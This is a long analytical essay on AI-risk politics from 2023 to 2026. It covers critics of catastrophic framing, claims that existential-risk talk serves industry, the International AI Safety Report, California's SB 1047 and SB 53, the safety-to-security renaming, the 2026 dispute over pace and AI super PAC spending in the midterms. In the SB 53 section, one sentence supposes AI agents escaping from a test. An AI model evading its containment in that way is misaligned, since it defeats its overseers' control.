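The most persistent outside critics study the harm AI does now. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that each side makes about the other. Critics of catastrophic framing say that its advocates rarely explain how AI would kill everyone, assign probabilities without evidence, and come mostly from a narrow, affluent and male section of society. The critics argue that such people are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everybody does, and so overlook what it does to others first. Some critics have lost jobs or struggled for funding after raising concerns about discrimination, and they resent seeing companies that ignored them pay for research on superintelligence.

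People worried about future dangers from AI complain that critics dismiss those dangers with insults instead of arguments. Calling a language model "spicy autocorrect" does not show that nobody could build a dangerous agent from one. If such an agent is possible, they argue, correcting bias in today's software while ignoring it would neglect a much greater danger.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most far-reaching criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that the same wish to perfect humanity now drives the effort to build artificial general intelligence. In their account, those who promise utopia and those who warn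 of extinction both treat the creation of such a machine as the central event of human history, and both give too little thought to the people this effort already harms.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can adequately test a system meant to do anything, because engineers test a product against its intended use. They recommend systems with narrow, well-defined tasks. This argument holds whatever one thinks about eugenics, and someone who fears extinction could accept it. The history is less persuasive as a reason to doubt the danger. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that "TESCREAL" lumps together quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who worry about it believe. Many researchers who gave AI Impacts a figure of 10% or more may never have heard of cosmism, one of those ideas.

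Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to describe the debate as two camps. They accept that there are real disagreements, chiefly about how likely uncontrollable AI is and whether to prioritize the greatest number of people or the worst off. But people on both sides distrust technology companies, blame competitive pressure, and support many of the same policies. Opinions also vary on matters that have little to do with either camp, such as open-source models, the race with other countries, and how much power companies should have. Someone might think extinction is unlikely and still want to halt AI development because of job losses.

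The surveys largely support Bristow and colleagues. The same respondents in the AI Impacts survey worry about deepfakes and take extinction seriously, and one of Field's experts complained that people associate catastrophe with rogue machines and forget "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Field's two sets of beliefs are compatible with this, because they show only which opinions tend to go together. They don't show that people divide into two groups, just as a correlation between height and weight doesn't mean that people come in two sizes. Bristow and colleagues are less helpful where the conflict is about money, because a foundation with one grant to give has to turn some applicants down, however much they have in common.

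### Is existential risk an industry strategy?

Heidy Khlaaf complains that talk of rogue machines suits AI companies. Her complaint is part of a wider suspicion that companies promote the fear of extinction to market their products and avoid liability. TVW describes sceptics who fear rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't, and LeCun calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

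The suspicion has some basis. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the United States Senate to license powerful AI systems, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that month's statement on extinction risk. A few weeks later TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch point to grants for alignment research from Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. These ties show that the industry and the safety community have been close, but not who influenced whom. People who had feared superintelligence for years helped found several of the companies.

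Many of the people who give warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google before he began to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, spent his career at a university. Coxon wrote as he resigned that this was "not a marketing stunt", and claimed that executives privately express fear but soften their language for the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If that is accurate, the companies' public statements play down the danger, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. But this is one man's account, from a post that tens of millions of people saw. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, by contrast, encouraged viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

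Lobbying is harder to interpret. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm, although it applied only to the most expensive models. Their opposition is evidence against the theory that large companies want catastrophe laws to keep out small competitors, but it is consistent with the theory that they talk about catastrophe as a distraction and want to avoid any law at all.

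Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 several companies wanted a slowdown, but the administration refused because "the Chinese won't pause". OpenAI had also paused parts of its own development after the Hugging Face break-in. These actions cost money, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a statement. They still have ordinary commercial explanations, since any company would stop work to repair a serious security failure, and a slowdown that binds everybody would protect whoever is ahead. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop on their own.

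Internal company documents would be better evidence. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues compared ExxonMobil's internal climate projections with its public statements and found that the company had predicted global warming accurately while publicly casting doubt on it. An investigator with access to an AI company's records could make the same comparison. The industry-strategy claim would look right if executives used low probabilities of catastrophe in private planning and high ones in speeches, and wrong if their private estimates matched or exceeded their public ones. Details of the company's lobbying would also help, because a sincere company should accept some rules that hurt it more than its competitors, such as liability for its own accidents.

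About half of Americans believe that executives who warn of extinction from AI mean it, and that may well be true. But executives can be sincere and still be wrong about the danger or about the laws they prefer. A company can select for convenient beliefs without telling anyone to lie, because people who think that AI is extremely dangerous and that the company would build it better than others would are likely to apply for jobs there.

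### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have tried to obtain expert advice that depends less on which experts are most vocal. After the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as chair and a secretariat in the British government. About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and around thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. A second edition appeared in February 2026. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the experts had the final say over the text of the AI report, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line.

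On loss of control, the report describes the range of expert views rather than giving a median. Its first edition says that some experts consider such an outcome implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It then sets out which capabilities a system would need and what tests have found so far, so a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. It explains its reasoning better than the other expert sources discussed here, but it is long and technical enough that most citizens will learn about it only through journalists.

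The report does fairly well at covering a broad range of risks. The 2025 edition covers bias, privacy, copyright, lost jobs and environmental costs alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. That division is sensible, but it means the report with "safety" in its title gives less space to discrimination as a topic.

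The report is weakest on inclusion. It brings in experts from many more countries than the companies' own reports do, and reviewers from industry and civil society commented on drafts, but nobody took part simply as a person affected by AI. The panel has no warehouse workers or benefits claimants, for example, who could supply evidence that the literature lacks.

The report is easy to revise. The team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology, and a later edition can drop a claim that turned out to be wrong. Laws are much harder to update, though. Readers outside the process can criticise the report but have no formal power to change it.

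The International AI Safety Report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It describes technical methods such as testing, monitoring and safeguards, and explains what Bengio and his colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may impose useless rules, while those who wait for proof may act too late. Leaving out recommendations helps experts who disagree about politics to work on one document. It also leaves ministers to choose between audits, liability and a moratorium, which respects the difference between knowing about a danger and having the right to decide what to do about it.

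## Four policy disputes from 2023 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report leaves the choice of policy to governments, which have been making such choices since 2023. Four disputes have enough of a public record to follow: the open letters and summit of 2023, two Californian bills, the retreat from the word "safety" in 2025, and the summer 2026 argument over slowing AI down.

A case study traces a decision through letters, drafts, guest lists and stated reasons. It can establish the order of events and sometimes a direct link, as when a politician reads out a campaigner's sentence, but it can't show what would have happened without the warning. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera suggested asking what the record must contain if an explanation is true. If a suspect committed a murder, for example, they must have been in town that day. Failing this "hoop test" clears the suspect,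 but passing it proves little, because thousands of other people were in town too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain if the suspect were innocent. Smoking guns are rare in AI policy because the conversations that might settle the matter usually take place in private.

These four disputes are also well known, and well-known cases probably make warnings of catastrophe look more powerful than they are, because there is much less to study when officials ignore a warning.

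### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, liability for harm and a way to tell synthetic media from real. It warned of losing control of civilisation, but also of propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May.

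Critics answered within days on the website of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. One of their grievances was that the first work the letter cited for the "profound risks" of AI was their own 2021 paper on language models. DAIR (2023) objected that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms", such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. That was an overstatement, because the letter mentions propaganda and proposes liability, though it leaves out data workers and artists. The critics called for regulation that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They agreed that technology executives should not make the decisions about AI, but added that academics who depend on industry money shouldn't either. They wanted a say for gig workers, immigrants subject to automated border controls, and artists whose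 work companies had taken.

Unlike the March letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May was a single sentence. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might "open up discussion". In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem and judges its importance but names no cause or specific remedy, which made it easy to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). None of them appears among the prominent signatories of the March letter, which would have stopped their work for half a year. In the same press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the sentence that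 newspapers printed did not include them.

That September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. She proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and made up of scientists, technology companies and independent experts. Earlier in the speech, she had invited trade unions to a separate summit on the labour market that would discuss AI among other things. She thus gave workers' representatives a role in questions about jobs but none in the body that would assess the risks to humanity.

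Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the events of 2023 were a successful diversion. In his account, officials in Washington and Brussels had previously taken "AI risks" to mean documented ones, and executives then talked up the end of civilisation to make those risks seem small. He uses von der Leyen's speech as part of his evidence because she praised the voluntary rules of seven American companies "a few seconds" after the quotation and later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

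The speech shows that the wording spread, but it hardly supports the rest of Kayser-Bril's account. Between the quotation and the praise, von der Leyen asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The Act that followed kept its rules on software for hiring, credit and policing, which it should have lost if fear of extinction had pushed present harms aside. The Commission did not propose delaying parts of it until November 2025. Worry about European competitiveness could also explain that delay, and the same speech supports this explanation, since von der Leyen announced a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi and promised to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25%. Kayser-Bril also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. His claim that the March letter had no effect on those who signed it is better supported,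 since Elon Musk called for a pause in March and announced a new AI company in July.

Campaigners made the opposite claim with equally thin evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the institute's letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and listed what had happened since: a stricter draft of the European law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The order of events is consistent with that claim, but also with the simpler explanation that ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, had made politicians pay attention to AI.

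Before the Bletchley summit in November, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to complain about who was going. The signatories included Amnesty International and the TUC, Britain's union federation. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to write the rules (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The harms they cited instead were people being sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

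The guest list partly supports the protesters. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 40 companies and related bodies, 20 of them based in the United States by the count in UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), and no trade unions. But it also lists 46 academic and civil society organisations, including the Algorithmic Justice League and two of the protesters, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, so the summit did include critics who study present harms. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had said that numbers were limited because the building was small and the organisers wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The size of the building explains why the list was short, but not why it included the defence technology companies Palantir and Helsing and left out the TUC, whose member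 unions represent 5.5 million people.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called bias, fairness and privacy critically important, but did not mention extinction. They promised joint research, better testing and further summits, but took on no binding duties and left each country free to choose its own policies. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also listed as results a new AI Safety Institute in Britain and the scientific report that Bengio would lead.

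The letter called for a pause, but the declaration did not. Securitization theory predicts that restraint will drop out of the discussion, but it also predicts exceptional measures, and there were none. A more ordinary explanation is that a pause would have needed the consent of the United States, China and companies whose attendance Sunak wanted because he hoped to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation.

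### California's two bills

California's case is closer to a controlled comparison. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on catastrophic harm, and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one in 2024 and signed the other in 2025.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to a committee analysis for the State Assembly. Its central concept was "critical harm", which the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explains as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or a model's own actions. This definition left out harm that builds up slowly, the kind Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, arrange outside testing and have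 a way to switch the model off. It also barred them from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

Bareis and colleagues call this framing alarmist, and quote a description of SB 1047's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill would have covered future models much as building codes cover buildings that nobody has started, even if the description does sound like science fiction. Most of the bill's duties were ordinary for a dangerous industry. Companies could even write their own safety protocols, though the attorney general would receive them and could sue.

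The bill's backers included Hinton, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which co-sponsored it. Opposition extended beyond the large companies. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition called the bill "fundamentally flawed" beyond repair and asked for national rules instead. OpenAI also thought the federal government should be in charge. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, which all support openly available models, complained that the bill's definitions were vague and its computing threshold would soon be obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. A group of researchers rejected the bill's premise. In a statement that CalChamber (2024) quoted with approval, they called its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and forecasts of AI risk unscientific.

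Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. (Bareis and colleagues put the veto in August.) He wrote to the state Senate that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who thought the state had no role, which had been one of the coalition's main arguments. He objected that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, while a large model doing something trivial would face strict rules. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a risky setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

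Citizens can examine these reasons, but the reasons don't fit together very well. If small models are also dangerous, the obvious amendment is to widen the bill. Pressure from business is a rival explanation for the veto. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry, and Newsom began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

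SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, helps distinguish between these explanations. It followed much of the advice he had requested from a group of academics, who in June 2025 recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, and a cost above $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
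| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Off switch | Required | Not required |
| Outside testing or audit | Required | Not required |

SB 53 kept the computing threshold, his main stated objection, but imposed much lighter duties. A later committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists how legislators had already scaled back the bill. They reduced the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep risk assessments of their internal models private. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A company whose agents escaped from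 a test without injuring anyone might therefore have nothing to report in those categories, a possible gap that is harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in.

Simple obedience to lobbyists doesn't explain both decisions either. An earlier analysis for the California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, although Anthropic supported it. The explanation that fits best is that Newsom would accept a law on catastrophic risk if it cost companies little. But between the two decisions, the Trump administration also abandoned its predecessor's approach to AI safety, and Newsom had already written in his veto message that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

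Nobody in this dispute used emergency powers, and the public debate lasted two years. Three Senate committees had passed the second bill with no votes against by the time of the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The bill kept the catastrophic frame in its definitions but dropped the strongest remedies.

### From safety to security in 2025

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers invited more than a thousand people, including trade unionists and campaigners, and the agenda covered work, culture, energy use and AI in the public interest. The summit therefore included much of what the protesters of 2023 had asked for.

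Catastrophic risk received less attention at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 than it had at Bletchley. JD Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it gave too little attention to the technology's growing risks. Unions and campaigners had also called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", but they objected that it focused too much on speculative catastrophic risks.

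Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the Commerce Department gave the center a similar list of national security risks and asked it to assess foreign AI systems. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

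Sears's argument that national security tends to take priority over the security of humanity fits these events well. Governments met to discuss a danger to everyone, and fifteen months later they were talking about their own industries and their rivals' models. There is less support for Leicht's warning, made at about this time, that securitization would move decisions about AI out of public view. Neither institute received emergency powers, and the American administration was removing rules. Kyle used the word "security" to narrow an agenda so that it no longer covered bias, which is a present harm.

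The risks that gained from the British name change were hacking, fraud and weapons, several of which are also present harms. The more speculative risk on the old agenda, that a machine might escape human control, did not obviously benefit. The British case therefore does not prove the distraction claim.

The change of governments is the most obvious alternative explanation for all this. Labour had come to power in Britain in July 2024 with a programme centred on economic growth, and Trump had returned in January 2025 promising to undo Biden's AI policies. British ministers also had reasons unrelated to AI, such as trade, to stay close to Washington. It is also uncertain how much the renaming mattered, because the British institute had worked on cyberattacks, dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, and autonomous systems from the start. To find out, a researcher would have to compare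 its staff, budget and published tests before and after February 2025. Ministers made the decision themselves and announced it when it was complete.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

Warnings of catastrophe returned in the summer of 2026, this time led by people inside the AI companies. In July, staff at several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, with the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation still in the news, Amodei echoed the phrase in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

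The sentence the executives signed in 2023 proposed no remedy. They now agreed in general on a slower pace, but each company would act alone only on the part that did not slow it down. Evaluators can work inside a company without slowing its training of models. The companies have an honest reason for not slowing down alone, since they may fall behind, although Geoffrey Irving had argued that companies exaggerate that difficulty.

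Within days, politicians who rarely agree were raising the same concerns. On 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Common Dreams reported that experts, industry insiders and campaign groups also took part. Sanders said at the event that the public had had "virtually no input" into a revolution run by a handful of the world's richest people. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called in a video for mandatory safeguards and testing before development went any further.

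In 2026, Sanders and Van Hollen combined a warning about loss of control with a complaint about wealth and power. DAIR had argued in 2023 that talk of powerful machines obscured the concentration of power. The same coverage reported widespread support for limits on new data centres because of concerns about water supplies and electricity prices. This suggests a rival explanation for the breadth of the revolt. Many people may have joined the debate because of a building site near their home, and picked up the arguments about extinction later or not at all.

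Trump had already dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", and Axios reported that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. A supporter made the case better than he did in a column for Townhall, a conservative website, calling the alarm a moral panic. The column quoted Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who told his voters that a representative betrays them if he gives up his judgement to their opinion. The columnist accepted that some rules might be necessary, such as ones to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, but thought that halting the whole industry would be suicidal.

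Burke's principle is respectable, and majorities have often been wrong. But it requires a representative to exercise judgement on the question, and someone who says "hoax" is refusing to discuss it. The column also has weak evidence for its claim of a "sea change" in opinion within a year. It compares a poll about data centres with a later poll about the destruction of humanity, and the two questions have little in common.

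On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Press accounts mention no limit on the pace of development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

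Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump put "super intelligence" in the title of an agreement. This is decent evidence that the warnings had changed the White House's agenda, but much weaker evidence that they had shaped the remedy. Van Hollen attributed the government's general inaction to an "implicit deal" in which technology investors paid for Trump's return to office and received a free hand in exchange. The scale of the donations is consistent with such a deal but does not prove it. The heads of the leading laboratories had asked for a slower pace and had not got it, so this explanation must at least distinguish the investors from the laboratories. The administration's own reason, according to Axios, was that China would not pause. A third possibility is that Trump wanted something to show worried voters five weeks before the midterm elections. All three explanations could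 be true, and only drafts of the accord or the recollections of people who were present would show how much each mattered.

### Who joined the debate and who made the decision

The five tests give quite different results for the four disputes, and sometimes for different stages of the same one.

| Test | Letters and Bletchley, 2023 | Californian bills, 2024–2025 | Paris and the institutes, 2025 | Dispute over pace, 2026 |
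|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of agenda | Mixed: the declaration covers bias and privacy, the sessions mostly the newest models | Good: legislators passed other bills on present harms in the same months | Good in Paris, narrower at the renamed British institute | Good: extinction, jobs, data centres and corporate power |
| Inclusion | Poor for workers, fair for researchers and campaigners | Fairly good: open hearings with organised supporters and opponents | Good in Paris, poor in the decisions on the institutes | Good in the public argument, poor in the accord |
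| Reason-giving | Poor in the one-sentence statement, better in the longer letter and DAIR's reply | Good: published analyses and a reasoned veto | Mixed: ministers explained their priorities but not the trade-offs | Mixed: a detailed essay on one side, "hoax" on the other |
| Range of remedies | Began with a moratorium and ended with research and testing | Wide at first, then narrowed to transparency | Narrow: bans and a pause played little part | Very wide in public, narrow in the accord |
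| Revisability | Easy to revise, but with few duties to revise | Good: a failed bill returned in another form, and officials must review its definitions every year | Ministers can change course, outsiders can only object | Companies can leave the accord, citizens cannot amend it |

The debate widened. In 2023 the best-known texts came from researchers, executives and two nonprofits, and unions and rights groups had to write their own letter to object. By September 2026 a socialist senator and a nationalist broadcaster were making the same demand on the same platform, and a ban, which hardly any politician would have supported in 2023, had a sponsor in the Senate. This is evidence against the prediction that catastrophic framing drives bans and joint restraint out of the discussion, at least outside official decision-making.

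The way governments and companies make these decisions shows less sign of change. In 2023 von der Leyen praised seven American companies for accepting voluntary rules, and the US federal government's main response in September 2026 was a voluntary agreement with six. Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were in both groups. The number of parties who had to agree even fell, from 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley to one president and six executives.

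Representative government always leaves decisions to a few people, so that is not a problem in itself. Habermas and Gutmann and Thompson ask whether those few have to answer to everyone else. Newsom alone could veto SB 1047, but he had to give his reasons in writing, and Wiener could rewrite the bill and try again. Nobody outside the companies and the White House had a comparable way to reopen the accord, although Congress could in principle replace it with a law.

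California's better record suggests that the procedure may matter more than the frame. SB 1047 was about mass casualties, a subject as alarming as any raised in Washington or at Bletchley, yet the debate over it had open hearings, organised opponents and published reasons. A legislature imposes these on every bill, whereas the host of a summit or accord chooses who takes part. With only four disputes, and with California home to both the companies and many of their critics, this could still be a coincidence. A useful check would be to look at other state legislatures that have considered bills on catastrophic AI risk, including those that rejected them and never made the news.

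## The 2026 United States midterm elections

An election tests how much voters care about AI as well as what they think of it. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, 35 senators and many governors, and Democrats won control of Congress. Candidates talked about AI more than in any earlier national campaign. But voters mostly heard about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, and their effect on electricity bills. The two biggest political funding networks concerned with AI rarely mentioned AI in their advertisements.

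### Two networks and their donors

The AI industry funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that one network, Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

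The funding group Public First, which is separate from the London pollster of the same name, wants stronger safeguards. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) names its founders as two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which had given $20 million by June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Millions more came from donors whose names are not public. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that an arm called Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic.

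Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays The Intercept's summary of the model, which is to raise a very large sum, use some of it to punish candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and spread the rest among possible allies in both parties. Both AI networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, both promote AI and get most of their money from the technology business. Their fight was therefore largely between two parts of one industry over how much regulation it should accept.

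### Why the totals differ

Press reports of the networks' spending range from $37 million to well over $100 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Money behind Leading the Future by September | Scripps News |
| $80 million | Money that Public First Action had raised by September | Scripps News |
| $37 million | Both networks' election spending up to June | Los Angeles Times |
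| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | HR NEWS, from The Intercept |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, from the tracker Tech Influence Watch |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | The funding group Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

The last two rows add up to $117 million, which is $38 million more than the tracker found. Some of the difference comes from races outside Congress, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. Some may come from transfers. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the funding group Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's two AI safety bills.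 A tracker could list that money under the committee that received it. These items are too small to explain the whole difference. The rest probably went to staff, research and general advertising about AI policy, which the law doesn't require a group to assign to a particular race.

Even the higher spending figures may be too low. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. If its donors gave the full $125 million, it spent about $105 million, nearly twice Bloomberg's minimum.

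By any of these counts the AI networks were not the biggest spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

### Win rates and safe seats

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when Bloomberg counted. The funding group Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. A reader could easily conclude from these win rates, 85% and 59%, that the wing of the industry that favors lighter regulation had the better election.

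The comparison is misleading because the candidates' chances were so different. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning without any help and eight who have an even chance. On average, 43 of the 48 will win, or 90%, even if the group's money changes no votes. Leading the Future's actual list was similar. The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. According to The Intercept, as reported by HR NEWS, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

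Candidates backed by AI money did poorly in competitive races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent over $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. But most Republicans in close races probably would have lost that year anyway, so these losses do not show that AI money hurt them. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing each candidate's result with a forecast made before the advertisements began.

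Money can influence primaries more easily, since few people vote and many don't know the candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them for that reason. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC that Brockman backed spent $877,000 on advertising for an opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such sums, though the margin suggests that the advertising was not the only reason he lost. Influence is more plausible in the primary of Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The funding group Public First spent more than $1.6 million on it, and she won narrowly, according to Bloomberg.

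Donating to a candidate who is certain to win can still make sense if the donor wants access. Bloomberg points out that blocking or weakening a federal law is much easier than passing one, because a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, similarly said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. However, recipients don't always do what their backers hope. Donalds publicly supported state AI laws that Leading the Future's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

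### Advertisements that left AI out

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital advertisements "largely avoided the very issue they're trying to influence". One advertisement told Oregon voters that Representative Val Hoyle stood up to drug companies and fought for local jobs. The first advertisement in Leading the Future's campaign praised Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, as a Trump conservative and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment".

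The oddest case is Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah. She has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, and members of Congress rarely address catastrophic risk much more directly than that. The funding group Public First supported her. An AI-funded advertisement told her voters that Trump had said she would never let them down.

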